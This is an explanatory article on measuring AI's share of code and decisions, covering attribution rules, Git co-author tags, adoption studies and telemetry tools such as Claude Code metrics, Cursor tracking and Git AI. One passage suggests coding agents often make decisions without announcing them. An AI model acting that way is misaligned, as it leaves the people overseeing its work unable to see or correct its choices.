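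People may not notice these smaller decisions. Kim and colleagues showed ten participants an analysis of their own travel-planning chats, and the participants then rated their contribution to the execution 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. The sample is tiny, and the scores shown on the screen may have swayed them, but the result is a reason to be cautious about asking people who decided what.

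How a person and an AI communicate can also change the measured shares. In simulations where models played both parts, making the simulated user vaguer raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%. A good measure should reflect this, because vague instructions leave more decisions to the assistant. The assistant's share was also higher when it had to send a message before each use of a tool (42.9%) than when it could act without one (24.5%), which is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues suggest that the messages gave it more chances to propose next steps. Part of the gap may also come from decisions that the quieter assistant made without announcing them, as coding agents often do, and a method based on the conversation could easily miss those decisions.

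Decision rules can also credit people with decisions they barely made. Suppose an agent works overnight, compares two designs and asks permission to use the one it recommends, and the engineer types "yes" without reading the comparison. A classifier may well record that as a planning decision by the user. If people do this often, the resulting figure will make AI look less autonomous than it is.

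### What would have existed without the AI

A counterfactual rule compares each piece of work with what would have happened without AI, the same comparison a company makes when it says AI sped up its research. If the engineer would have written an equally good loader by hand in two days, AI saved two days and added no code. If nobody would have found the time, AI gets credit for the whole loader. The rule also recognises small jobs that people would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, suggests that small fixes of this kind could add up to larger productivity gains.

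A problem arises when several contributors are necessary. The loader might not exist without the agent, and it would not exist without the engineer's request, so each gets 100% of the credit. The opposite problem arises when a human reviewer and an AI reviewer both find the same bug. Neither gets any credit, because the bug would still have been found without either one of them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging. It considers every order in which the contributors could have joined the work and takes the average of what each one adds on joining. Write $v$ for the value that a given group would produce. With two contributors, AI's credit is

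$$\phi_{\text{AI}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{AI}) - v(\text{nobody})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{engineer})\big].$$

Suppose the finished loader saves 10 hours of computing a week. In the same working time, the engineer alone would have produced one that saves 4 hours, and the agent alone one that saves 6. AI's credit is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 4) = 6 \text{ hours},$$

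or 60%, and the engineer gets the other 40%. The credits always add up to the total.

But only the 10 hours actually happened. The other two numbers are invented, and the split depends heavily on them. If the engineer alone would have produced nothing in that time, AI's share rises to 80%. If "the agent alone" means an agent that nobody has asked for anything, its value is zero and its share falls to 30%.

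To replace the guesses, the team would have to redo the task with each contributor missing. Rerunning the agent is easy, but repeating the human's work requires a comparable engineer who has not seen the answer. The number of combinations doubles with each new contributor. Adding a second agent, a human reviewer and an AI reviewer to the loader would give five contributors and 32 combinations.

Researchers who apply Shapley values to AI-generated images avoid these reruns by estimating the missing values. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) scores each combination by how closely its output resembles the final image, and notes that the rewards often skew towards Stable Diffusion, the image model. *AME* (2026) notes that weak contributors can receive undeserved credit from small combinations, so the method needs a penalty to correct for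 this. Similarity would be an even worse guide for code, where a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Shapley values are therefore most useful for a few tasks that a team is willing to repeat, and impractical for a whole codebase.

### Who answers for the result

Ye would start from accountability, asking whether some person understands a judgment, endorses it and will correct it if it is wrong. A peer reviewer may adopt a criticism that a model wrote if the reviewer has checked it and can defend it. The same rule credits the loader to the engineer, who has to explain and repair it if it corrupts a training run. This fits how organisations already assign responsibility, and it gives people a reason to read what they submit.

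A rule that credits the human approver fails almost completely as a measure of AI's role. If an agent writes 5,000 lines overnight and an engineer approves them unread, the rule still credits the engineer with everything. A company that requires a human approver for every merge would report an AI share of zero, however little the approvers understood. Ye acknowledges that a person can be formally responsible for a judgment whose substance came largely from AI.

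Accountability is more useful as a separate measurement. A team could sample merged changes and ask the person named on each one to explain how it works and why it is safe. The team would learn a good deal about oversight from the share of changes that the named person can't explain, and none of the other rules can provide that figure.

### Authorship as reviewers perceive it

A reviewer often has to decide who wrote a change without knowing any of this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call the reviewer's impression "perceived authorship" and distinguish it from the actual origin of each line. Reviewers infer it from cues such as the description, the tests, the commits and signs that somebody adapted the code by hand. The data loader would probably pass for human work, because it arrives under the engineer's name with 30 hand-edited lines and the reviewer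 can't see the three rejected versions.

The researchers surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries and asked each one matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Of these practitioners, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the correctness of AI-authored code. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 43.9% would block an AI-authored pull request until the doubt was resolved, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing an AI-authored pull request for 29.3%, and a human-authored one for 14.6%.

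These are reports of what people think they do. The paper cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no statistically supported effect. As Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, respondents may have drawn the line between human and AI authorship in different places, which makes perceived authorship a poor basis for estimating the share of code written by AI. If reviewers do treat code that looks AI-written more strictly, contributors also have a reason to make AI work look human.

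The survey suggests that a good time to collect better evidence is when someone submits a pull request, because they still remember what was generated and what was manually edited. Among respondents, 35.6% chose a summary of this as one of the most useful things to receive with an AI-authored pull request.

### The copyright test

The US copyright test of authorship decides what the law protects, not who did the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright covers a human author's original expression, even in a work that also includes AI-generated material. It does not cover purely AI-generated material or material where a person had too little control over the expression. The report finds that prompts alone do not give enough control with current technology, and that mixed cases need individual analysis. A federal appeals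 court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that only a human can be an author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). Under this test, the engineer's request for a faster loader would earn no protection, but the 30 rewritten lines might. The law can still affect a team's attribution records. An unofficial Apache Software Foundation draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, cites *Thaler* and advises contributors to name the person who made the substantive creative choices as the author, even if AI drafted parts of the code. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting their engineers' contributions because protection for AI-written code is uncertain. Companies that keep records to secure copyright have a reason to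 make the human part look large.

### Writing the rule down

The proportional text rule is the best choice for reporting the share AI wrote, because outsiders can check it against records. An autonomy figure needs a rule that counts decisions. It should report planning and execution separately, so that many small choices do not hide who set the direction. A full entry for the loader might read: "AI wrote 170 of 200 lines. It made one of three planning decisions and eight of ten execution decisions. The engineer chose one of four versions and can explain the code."

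The written rule should also settle unclear cases before counting begins. It should state whether renaming a variable makes a line count as human-written, and who gets credit when a person types a fix that an agent dictated. Discarded versions should be left out of the line count, but the team should record how many there were. A "both" category is useful for lines that a person and an agent reworked several times, as long as the team publishes its size and doesn't count those lines as human or AI work without saying so.

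Some changes deserve a description as well as a number. *From Formulation to Articulation* recommends that mathematicians describe the main components AI helped to develop and any decisive contributions they can distinguish, without trying to attribute every step of a proof. A company that merges tens of thousands of changes a day cannot describe them all this way, but it could describe a sample and the most important ones.

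Before publishing a figure, the team should have two people independently apply the rule to the same sample, because people who read the evidence similarly can still judge it differently. In a small exercise by Kim and colleagues, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants read the same logs of how students had used AI for an assignment and identified broadly similar patterns of use. One then gave a student a score of 0, while the other kept the original score of 100.

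## Reading co-author tags in the commit history

The commit history is usually the easiest place to find evidence for an attribution rule. Many coding agents add a co-author tag when they make a commit, so a team can calculate the share of tagged commits in an afternoon. But that share depends on people's settings and habits as well as on how much work AI did, so it can overstate or understate AI's contribution.

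### How a tag gets into a commit

Git lets anyone end a commit message with lines of the form "name: value", known as trailers. Long before coding agents existed, programmers who worked together used one of these, "Co-authored-by", to name the second person. Git doesn't check whether the line is true. Either a person or an agent can add it, or delete it before saving the commit.

By default, Claude Code ends its commit messages with a note that it generated the work, followed by a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6" and a no-reply email address, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. VelvetShark, a developer's website, reports that the line names whichever model made the commit. Users can reword the text or remove it by replacing it with an empty string. Settings that a company's administrators deploy override those of individual users, so a company could keep the tag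 on for everyone.

The evidence on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is less consistent. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) state in *Agentic Much?* that Codex does not sign its commits, partly because it works mainly through pull requests. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) describes a setting that controls a co-author tag in the command-line version. The two sources may be describing different ways of running Codex. The second gives an example in which commits from automated jobs carry the tag, but commits made under a profile called "explore" do not. A research team that copied this example would have no tags on much of its experimental code.

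Cursor, an AI code editor, also names its agent as a co-author, and users can switch this off. GitHub's Copilot has an agent that commits under its own account. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, has a separate setting, off by default, that controls whether the commits of people using Copilot there mention it.

Some projects have their own rules. The Linux kernel asks contributors to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. Only people may add "Signed-off-by", which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. Toolmakers have begun to support more than one style. Amolith's *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by* replaced the on/off switch in the coding agent Crush with a choice of trailers. Its own commit message ends with "Assisted-by: Claude Sonnet 4.5 via Crush", so a search for "Co-authored-by" alone would miss it.

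Such a search can also miss people who try to be especially open about using AI. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) recommends configuring Git to list Claude Code as the author and committer of its own work, and turning off the co-author tag because it is no longer needed.

### Searching for tags and other marks

One Git command lists the commits that Claude Code tagged on the main branch in July 2026:

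```
git log main --no-merges --since=2026-07-01 --until=2026-08-01 \
  -i --grep="^co-authored-by:.*noreply@anthropic" --format="%h %an %s"
```

The command searches for the no-reply address because some human programmers are named Claude. It ignores case because agents don't always capitalize the trailer the same way. Running it again without the `-i` and `--grep` options gives the denominator.

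A thorough search also needs the marks that agents leave elsewhere. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, catalogued these and recorded roughly how often GitHub's own search found each one on 20 October 2025:

| Tool | Most common author or co-author mark | Branch name prefix | Typical files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.7 million | 20,700 | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/` |
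| Codex | 305 | 2.1 million | `.codex/` |
| Cursor | 206,000 | 209,000 | `.cursor/`, `.cursorrules` |
| Copilot | 190,000 | 338,000 | `copilot-instructions.md` |

Codex's name appeared on more than two million branches, the separate lines of work from which people open pull requests, but anyone who had searched only the commits would have concluded that almost nobody used it.

Files are weaker evidence because a file of instructions for an agent shows only that somebody set one up, not which commits it contributed to. Dozens of agents now use `AGENTS.md`, so the file doesn't show which one was used. Robbes and colleagues left out `CONVENTIONS.md`, which the agent Aider recommends, because many projects use that filename for coding style guides written for people.

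For *Agentic Much?*, the team turned these marks into a procedure that a company could adapt:

1. Choose a period and collect the commits that reached the main branch.
2. Compare each commit's author and co-authors with a list of known agents.
3. Find pull requests whose branch name or label identifies an agent, and mark the commits that the pull request's author made in them.
4. Trace those commits to the main branch, where squash and rebase merges will have given them new identifiers.
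5. Remove merge commits, reverts, version updates and the work of non-AI bots, such as the ones that update dependencies.
6. Divide the marked commits by all that remain.

The list of agents needs regular updates. Robbes and colleagues maintain 79 patterns for authors, 93 for files, 20 for branches and four for labels, covering 63 agents. The value of searching for more than agent authors and co-author tags varies by project. In go-git, a version of Git written in Go, 269 of 731 commits in the year to July 2026 carried a recognisable AI mark, but a search limited to agent authors and co-author tags finds 12 of them.

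Two members of the team checked about 400 of the marked commits by hand. They judged 370 to be clear cases of agent use, 19 borderline and eight wrongly marked, though a further look found evidence of an agent in three of the eight. Most of the borderline commits were small fixes, such as those made after a code review. A mark is therefore good evidence that an AI tool took part. The check didn't cover unmarked commits, so it can't show how many AI commits the search missed. It also didn't measure how much of each marked commit the agent wrote.

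### Why tags go missing

A co-author tag is most commonly missing because a person let an agent write the code and then committed it by hand. The agent can only tag commits it makes itself. Text pasted from a chat window and code from autocomplete have the same problem.

Other people remove the tags on purpose. Robbes and colleagues found projects where developers had used instruction files to tell Claude Code not to sign commits, and one developer had set up an automatic job to strip the labels Codex adds to pull requests. The motive isn't always to deceive. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer worried about a Copilot tag appearing without warning: "Now I could look like I use a not-company-approved AI."

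Squash merging can lose tags too, but it can also increase the share of work that appears to involve AI. Suppose a pull request has ten commits, and an agent tagged three of them. If the co-author lines survive in the combined message, the history shows one commit with AI involvement, although seven of the original ten had no tag.

Co-author tags are probably missing more often in AI research code than elsewhere. Robbes and colleagues found that projects about agents, language models or OpenAI very often contained agent files, yet only a low to average share of their commits carried marks of AI use. They suspect that people who know these tools well are more likely to know how to hide the marks. If so, the problem may be especially common at AI companies, whose staff know the tools better than almost anyone.

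### Why a tag can overstate AI's part

A co-author tag can be accurate and still mislead readers about how much the agent wrote. If a researcher writes 300 lines by hand and asks an agent to "commit this", the agent may write only the message, but the commit gets the same tag as one the agent wrote entirely. This could be fairly common, since people in the SWE-chat data used agents for tasks such as handling Git even when they wrote all the code themselves.

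The search procedure also introduces errors. When Robbes and colleagues find a Codex pull request, they credit AI with every commit its author made there, including any the person wrote later to fix the agent's work. They decided that ignoring such pull requests would be worse, which seems right for a study of whether projects use agents at all. Someone estimating the AI-written share should treat these commits as mixed.

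The largest overstatement usually comes from counting every line in a tagged commit as AI-written, which amounts to the any-AI rule. Let $H$ be the lines that people wrote in tagged commits, $A$ the lines that AI wrote in untagged ones, and $N$ all the lines. Then

$$\text{tag-based share} - \text{true share} = \frac{H - A}{N}.$$

Suppose a month's work contains 10,000 lines, with 6,000 in tagged commits. If people wrote 1,200 of those 6,000 lines and AI wrote 800 of the other 4,000, the tag-based share is 60%, but AI actually wrote 56% of the lines. If AI wrote 2,000 of the untagged lines, its actual share is 68%. The count of tagged commits is often described as a minimum, which is roughly true for the number of commits AI took part in but not for the share of lines it wrote.

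### A pilot that measured 65%

*How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (Barazany, 2026) describes a company trial of Claude Code in which tags missed a good deal of AI work. Barazany, who leads AI at the payments company Nayax, ran scripts over the commit history of the 30 to 40 participating engineers and found that 65% of their commits had a Claude tag.

Some of the engineers had few tags, so Barazany asked them why. They had been working entirely with Claude Code but committing by hand out of habit, and they insisted that they had written every line of the pilot with it. Barazany concluded that the real figure was closer to 80%. If so, the tags caught about four in five of the AI commits:

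$$\frac{65}{80} \approx 81\%.$$

The 65% is a count, but the 80% is based on what a few engineers remembered. They may well have remembered correctly, but nobody checked their commits against the tool's logs. The correction also accounts only for missing tags, not for the lines people wrote in commits that involved Claude. If the engineers made 100 commits of equal size, 80 of them involved Claude, and people typed 30% of the lines in each of those 80, then Claude wrote 56% of the code, which is less than the 65% that Barazany calls a floor.

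Barazany would accept this, having deliberately counted commits rather than lines. But "65% of commits had a Claude tag" does not mean "65% AI-written code", as the article's own title puts it. The result is also weak evidence about other teams, since these engineers were in a trial of the tool.

### Four counts that measure different things

Public codebases have produced much lower figures than this, and the figures differ greatly from each other. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for any trace of an agent. Each project had at least 10 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. On 21 February 2026, 15,467 of them contained agent files or had told Git to ignore such files. Another 12,951 had no trace in their files but did have marked commits. Together these make up

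$$\frac{15{,}467 + 12{,}951}{128{,}018} = 22.20\%.$$

The team's high estimate allows for projects that hide both kinds of trace. Among projects with traces in their files, only 61.03% also had marked commits. If marks are equally likely to be missing in the other projects, the 12,951 represent about 21,220 actual users, and the share becomes

$$\frac{15{,}467 + 21{,}220}{128{,}018} = 28.66\%.$$

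Nobody knows whether that assumption holds, and Robbes and colleagues call the result a very rough approximation. The upward trend is more reliable. In an earlier version of the study, the range was 15.85–22.60% at the end of October 2025. By the end of May 2026, it had reached 31.63–38.23%.

RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* reports a far smaller number. The software industry analyst firm examined about 24,000 commits to fifteen widely used projects from the first half of 2026. Less than 1% listed an agent as author or had a co-author tag naming an AI tool. Two projects accounted for 73% of those commits, and almost half the projects had none.

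The rate is higher in a wider set of 5,682 GitHub repositories, which hold the code for the packages from sixteen registries that other software most depends on. In August 2025, 0.48% of their commits carried an explicit AI mark, and by July 2026 the share was 5.32%. For the first half of 2026, the period RedMonk studied, it was 4.13%.

The gap between that rate and RedMonk's comes mainly from the choice of projects. RedMonk's two kinds of mark appear in 0.54% of non-merge commits in its fifteen projects and 3.57% in the wider set. Adding "Assisted-by" lines and tool-specific marks raises these rates only to 1.05% and 4.13%. RedMonk deliberately favoured projects written in C, an older language, while the wider set includes many newer and smaller projects, as well as company-run ones.

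*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examines how developers describe their use of AI in 14,300 commits from January 2023 to December 2025. Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI-generated". Based on wording, a program classified 29.5% of the messages as explicit credit ("generated by Copilot"), 1.0% as acknowledging help and 64.8% as merely mentioning a tool.

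The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as AI usage in 95.2% of commits. The sample includes only commits that mention AI, so it can't show how common AI use is. Many of the mere mentions, such as "fix copilot bug", concern software that works with an AI tool.

| Count | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | 128,018 projects | 22.20–28.66% |
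| RedMonk | Commits with an AI author or co-author | About 24,000 commits in 15 projects | Under 1% |
| Widely used packages | Commits with any explicit AI mark | All non-merge commits in 5,682 repositories | 0.48%, rising to 5.32% |
| Kraishan | Commits that explicitly credit AI | 14,300 commits, found mostly by searching for AI terms | 29.5% |

These results don't contradict each other, because each row reports a different ratio. Robbes and colleagues would count a project with one marked commit among a thousand as a user of agents, even though only 0.1% of its commits are marked. Among the widely used packages, 19% of the active repositories had at least one marked commit over the year to July 2026, while 2.93% of all commits in the active repositories were marked.

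The same method can produce different estimates for different sets of projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied their procedure to 12,794 projects started after late August 2025. In early April 2026, they estimated that 71.83–76.15% of these used agents, compared with 26.46–32.89% of older projects. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents. An AI company's research code may have more in common with them than with RedMonk's fifteen projects, and Robbes and colleagues expect use in industry to be higher than in open source because employers pay for the tools. None of the four counts can replace a company's count of its own code.

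### Why developers disclose or stay vague

Kraishan argues that open-source communities expect developers to be open about where code came from, but a developer who admits to using AI may expect a colder reception. Mentioning the tool without saying what it did is a compromise between these pressures. Among the 3,239 commits that Kraishan could link to a pull request, those with explicit credit drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, though the tone of the discussion stayed neutral.

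Tool defaults may be a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% gave explicit credit, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Claude Code adds its credit line automatically, while someone who accepted a Copilot suggestion would usually have had to type one. Explicit credit also rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025, and Claude Code first appeared in February 2025. Kraishan attributes the rise to changing community norms, but it could equally be due to a change in which tools people used. Commit messages alone can't separate the two explanations because they don't record whether anyone chose to give credit.

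### Tags and autonomy

A co-author tag is poor evidence of how autonomously an agent worked, because it looks the same whether a person checked each edit or left the agent running overnight. A commit with an agent as its author is slightly better evidence, since some agents commit this way when assigned a whole task. In the widely used packages, agent-authored commits made up 0.40% of the total in August 2025 and 0.41% in July 2026. Nearly all of the growth in AI-attributed commits came from those that declared AI assistance, which rose from 0.08% to 4.92%.

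Co-author tags don't show whether agents gained autonomy that year. A long unsupervised run in Claude Code normally produces a commit with a human author and a co-author tag. Anyone who follows the advice in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* will list the agent as the author even after supervising every step. Measuring autonomy requires records of what the person and the agent did during the session.

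### When a tool's default changes

Suppose a team makes 1,000 commits a month and its agents write 600 of them. In June the tool's co-author tag is off by default, and so few people have turned it on that only 60 commits are tagged. In July an update turns it on for everyone, and 540 commits are tagged. The share of commits tagged as AI work rises from 6% to 54%, although agents wrote 600 commits in both months.

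Visual Studio Code made a change of this kind. *WTF*, a report from the German technology site heise, describes a test of version 1.118 in which the setting that adds Copilot as a co-author was on by default. Several users complained that their commits named Copilot when they hadn't used it. Dmitriy Vasyura, the developer who had approved the change, apologised for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. According to It's FOSS, a site that covers open-source software, the fix turned the setting off by default and corrected the fault that had added Copilot's name to other people's work. The number of Copilot tags could therefore rise and fall over those releases even if Copilot use stayed the same.

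RedMonk acknowledges that its data can't separate new tagging from new use, though other evidence sometimes helps. In the widely used packages, commits with a Claude Code co-author tag rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, and the number of repositories with such commits rose from 39 to 190. Claude Code already added its tag by default in 2025, so a new default is unlikely to be the cause. Anthropic released two new models in February, which makes a real increase in use more plausible. But part of the rise could come from existing users who began letting Claude Code make their commits.

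A fall in tags can mislead in the same way. Robbes and colleagues looked at the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in their share of marked commits. Half of them had added or updated instructions for an agent after the drop, so they probably hadn't given up on agents.

A team that tracks tags over time should therefore report each tool separately and record when its version or settings changed. It can also compare the number of tags with something those settings don't affect, such as the number of agent sessions in the tool's logs. If tags double in the week of an update while sessions stay level, the update is a more likely cause than increased use of the tool.

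## Using tool logs to trace lines to their source

A coding agent's logs can show which lines it wrote even when the engineer commits by hand and nobody adds a co-author tag. The agent's software handles the text before Git does, so it can record each edit as it happens. But finding those edits in the merged code is difficult once people and other programs have changed them.

### From an edit to a credited line

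A typical telemetry pipeline has four steps:

1. The tool records each edit, including the file, the lines, the time and usually the session.
2. It stores either the text or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the text. Fingerprints let a company compare code without keeping a copy, but changing a single character produces a different fingerprint.
3. When a pull request merges, the system compares the lines it added with the stored edits.
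4. The system credits matching lines to AI and usually treats the rest as human.

Suppose an agent writes 500 lines of a program for testing models. The engineer accepts them all, then discards 200, rewrites 60 of the remaining 300 and adds 100 by hand. A code formatter changes the layout of another 40 of the agent's lines. The merged pull request has 400 lines: 200 exactly as the agent wrote them, 40 with a new layout, 60 rewritten and 100 from the engineer.

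| What the pipeline credits to AI | AI lines | Whole | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line the engineer accepted | 500 | 600 | 83% |
| Merged lines that match exactly | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| Merged lines that match apart from formatting | 240 | 400 | 60% |
| The whole pull request, if an agent took part | 400 | 400 | 100% |

Under the proportional text rule, the agent's share is 60% if rewritten lines count as human and 75% if they count as the agent's. The 83% figure includes 200 lines that nobody kept, and the 100% figure shows only that an agent took part.

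### Counting accepted lines

Acceptance counts are the easiest to produce because they don't require access to the merged code. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code defines "lines of code accepted" as the lines Claude wrote and users accepted, with no adjustment for later deletions. An agent that rewrites a function three times before it works may therefore add all three versions to the total. Acceptance is also weak evidence that anyone read the code, since many experienced users approve every action automatically.

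Some agents have no acceptance step. GitHub's *Lines of code metrics* explains that its Copilot agent edits files directly, so GitHub counts the lines the agent adds and deletes but does not count those edits as suggested lines. A team that divides all added lines by all suggested lines could get an "acceptance rate" above 100%.

The scope of the totals can also change. In April 2026, GitHub began including command-line use in Copilot's main totals. It warned customers who had assumed the totals covered only editors that their numbers would rise (*Copilot CLI activity now included in usage metrics totals and feature breakdowns*, 2026). According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), versions 1.0.57 to 1.0.64 of the command-line tool may slightly undercount generated code. These changes could explain part of a rise that spring.

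### How Claude Code matches lines to a pull request

When a pull request merges, Claude Code's contribution metrics system extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited matching files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It then compares the added lines with what Claude wrote in those sessions.

Before the comparison, the system trims the space around each line, collapses repeated spaces, standardises quotation marks and converts the text to lower case. After that, these two lines are identical:

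```
    optimizer = "AdamW"
optimizer  =  'adamw'
```

None of these steps rejoins a line that a formatter has split in two. Anthropic says the system uses "multiple strategies" for matching but does not describe them, so the system may miss such lines. The 60% in the example holds only if the system recognises all 40 reflowed lines.

Edited lines are harder to settle. Claude Code gets no credit for code that developers changed by more than 20%, but Anthropic does not say whether it measures the change for each line or for a larger block. Suppose that 25 of the 60 rewritten lines differ from the agent's draft only in a short variable name. Measured line by line, the share would be

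$$\frac{200 + 40 + 25}{400} \approx 66\%.$$

If the system measured the agent's 300 surviving lines as one block, the 60 rewritten lines would be exactly 20% of it. All 300 lines would count, giving the agent a 75% share, but rewriting one more line could reduce that share to zero.

The system leaves out several kinds of material that would distort the count:

- lock files, which list the exact versions of other software that a program needs
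- generated code and build directories
- saved test data
- lines of more than 1,000 characters, which a program probably generated

It also ignores blank lines, lone brackets and lines of three characters or fewer, which would match almost anything. Anthropic says this filter applies to the lines it credits to Claude Code. If the total still includes blank lines and brackets, a pull request written entirely by Claude would score below 100%.

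These exclusions remove much of the generated code that distorted the hypothetical week's figures. But the list omits experiment configurations, so configuration files that a script writes may stay in the total. They would count as work done without AI if their text does not appear in any Claude Code session.

Anthropic says it counts only lines where it has "high confidence" that Claude Code was involved, and it calls the metrics a deliberate underestimate of the tool's impact. It gives no probability or error rate, so in practice "high confidence" means a line passed the matching rules. Those rules can still credit Claude with a person's work. An engineer may type a common line, such as a standard library import, that Claude also wrote in the same file a week earlier. Claude may also rewrite a whole file to add a few comments, so that its output includes every line the engineer had already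 typed there.

The pull request count is a much looser measure of Claude's contribution than the line count. A pull request counts as "with Claude Code" if it contains at least one matching line, so a 400-line change with one line from Claude counts as much as one that Claude wrote entirely. A company can therefore get both a high percentage of pull requests and a modest percentage of lines from the same dashboard.

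Research work is also more likely than product work to fall outside the system's coverage. If a researcher writes code with Claude and merges it six weeks later, after the experiment has worked, the session is too old to count. The system doesn't cover researchers who reach Claude through Anthropic's developer interface, or code on a company's own GitHub server. It ignores which branch a pull request merges into, so if a team merges a change into an experiment branch and later merges that branch into the main one, it may count the same lines twice.

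It is unclear whether Anthropic's own company-wide share comes from this system.

### Cursor's counts for each commit

Cursor divides the lines in each commit into three groups. According to Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, "Tab" lines come from accepted autocomplete suggestions and "Composer" lines from accepted agent edits. Cursor calculates the rest by subtraction:

$$\text{non-AI lines} = \max(0,\ \text{total lines} - \text{AI lines}).$$

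In Cursor's sample commit of 120 added lines, 50 come from Tab and 40 from Composer, leaving 30 non-AI lines. A reply on the company's forum, *Details on AI Code Tracking API*, describes non-AI lines as "manually added", but subtracting the Tab and Composer lines from the total does not establish that. A function pasted from a chatbot or code from another company's agent would also be counted as non-AI.

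The formula can also hide an overcount. If Cursor recorded 420 AI lines for the 400-line pull request, the subtraction would give −20, and Cursor would report zero non-AI lines. The report would omit the engineer's 100 lines without showing an error. A team should look for commits where the AI lines exceed the total.

Cursor tracks commits on every branch and marks those on the main one, so a team can compare its experimental code with its merged code. But amending a commit can make it appear twice, and adding up the rows would then count its lines twice. Cursor also tracks only the codebase at the top level of the folder open in the editor, so it may miss work by a researcher who keeps several codebases side by side.

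Agents that run on Cursor's servers have caused gaps as well. One customer was labelling pull requests with the share of code Cursor had generated. The customer reported in *Add background agent commits to AI code tracking API* that the background agent's commits were missing, which made the metrics "completely off". Cursor's documentation now lists "cloud" as a source of commits, so the company may have fixed this.

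### Keeping a record beside the code

Other systems record who wrote each line before the commit, which avoids matching text afterwards. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, works with agents from several companies. According to the project, the agent triggers a checkpoint after each tool call that edits a file or runs a command. The checkpoint compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. Separate checkpoints record the engineer's edits between agent runs as human work.

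When the engineer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a note and attaches it to the commit without changing the code or the commit message. For one file, the note might contain:

```
evals/run_tests.py
  session_1 1-40,52-90
  session_2 41-51
```

Here one session wrote lines 1–40 and 52–90, and another wrote lines 41–51. The note also lists the agent, the model and the person, and links to the full session. The `git ai stats` command uses these records to count human and AI lines separately.

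Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a standard format for such records, so that different companies' tools can read them. Each record links ranges of lines to a conversation and labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A tool could label the example's 60 rewritten lines as mixed, giving 60% AI, 15% mixed and 25% human, which is more informative than any single percentage. With the "unknown" label, a team doesn't have to treat every gap in its logs as human work.

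The Agent Trace standard is at an early stage. *Agent Trace* (April 2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest from teams that need to trace changes. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* notes that no standard tool exists for reading the records.

Both systems credit an agent with code generated by scripts it runs. That may help the team find the source of a fault, but they still need to exclude generated files before calculating the share of code written by AI.

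### Rebases, squashes and file moves

Git AI attaches its notes to commit identifiers, and a rebase or squash creates commits with new identifiers. On an engineer's own machine, Git AI detects these operations and rewrites the notes to match. GitHub's servers do not run Git AI, so the notes are lost when someone presses "Squash and merge" on the website. Git AI's *CI Workflows* describes scripts that repair the notes after such a merge, but a team must set them up for each codebase.

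Agent Trace leaves the handling of rebases and merges to the developers of each tool that uses it. To find the source of a line, a tool looks up the commit that last changed the line and then finds the trace for that commit. If a rebase has changed the commit's identifier, the lookup fails unless the tool has updated the trace. The format also allows a fingerprint for each range of lines, which can identify a block after it moves to another file. But the fingerprint covers the whole range, so editing one line in a block of 50 breaks the match for all 50.

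| System | Squash on an engineer's machine | Squash on GitHub's website | File move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's contribution metrics | Little effect, because matching uses the merged text | Little effect | May lose credit if the file's new name no longer matches |
| Git AI | Moves the record to the new commit | Loses the record without an extra script | Known gap when someone uses Git's move command |
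| Agent Trace | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Can survive if the tool stored a fingerprint and the text is unchanged |

Before relying on Git AI, a team that squashes on GitHub's website should merge a small pull request of known authorship and check whether the finished commit still has its note.

### Which way the errors go

Gaps in the logs usually lower AI's measured share, because most systems treat a line without a record as human. Text pasted from a chat window is the most obvious case. If the engineer in the example had pasted 50 of the 100 lines counted as handwritten from a chatbot, AI would have written 290 of the 400 lines, or about 73%, but the match that ignores formatting would still give 60%.

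Updates to coding tools can cause trackers to miss AI edits. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that Copilot's command-line tool and the desktop version of Codex changed the names they use for editing tools, and that Cursor added a new one. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. A team would have seen its recorded share of AI-written code fall even though its engineers were working as before.

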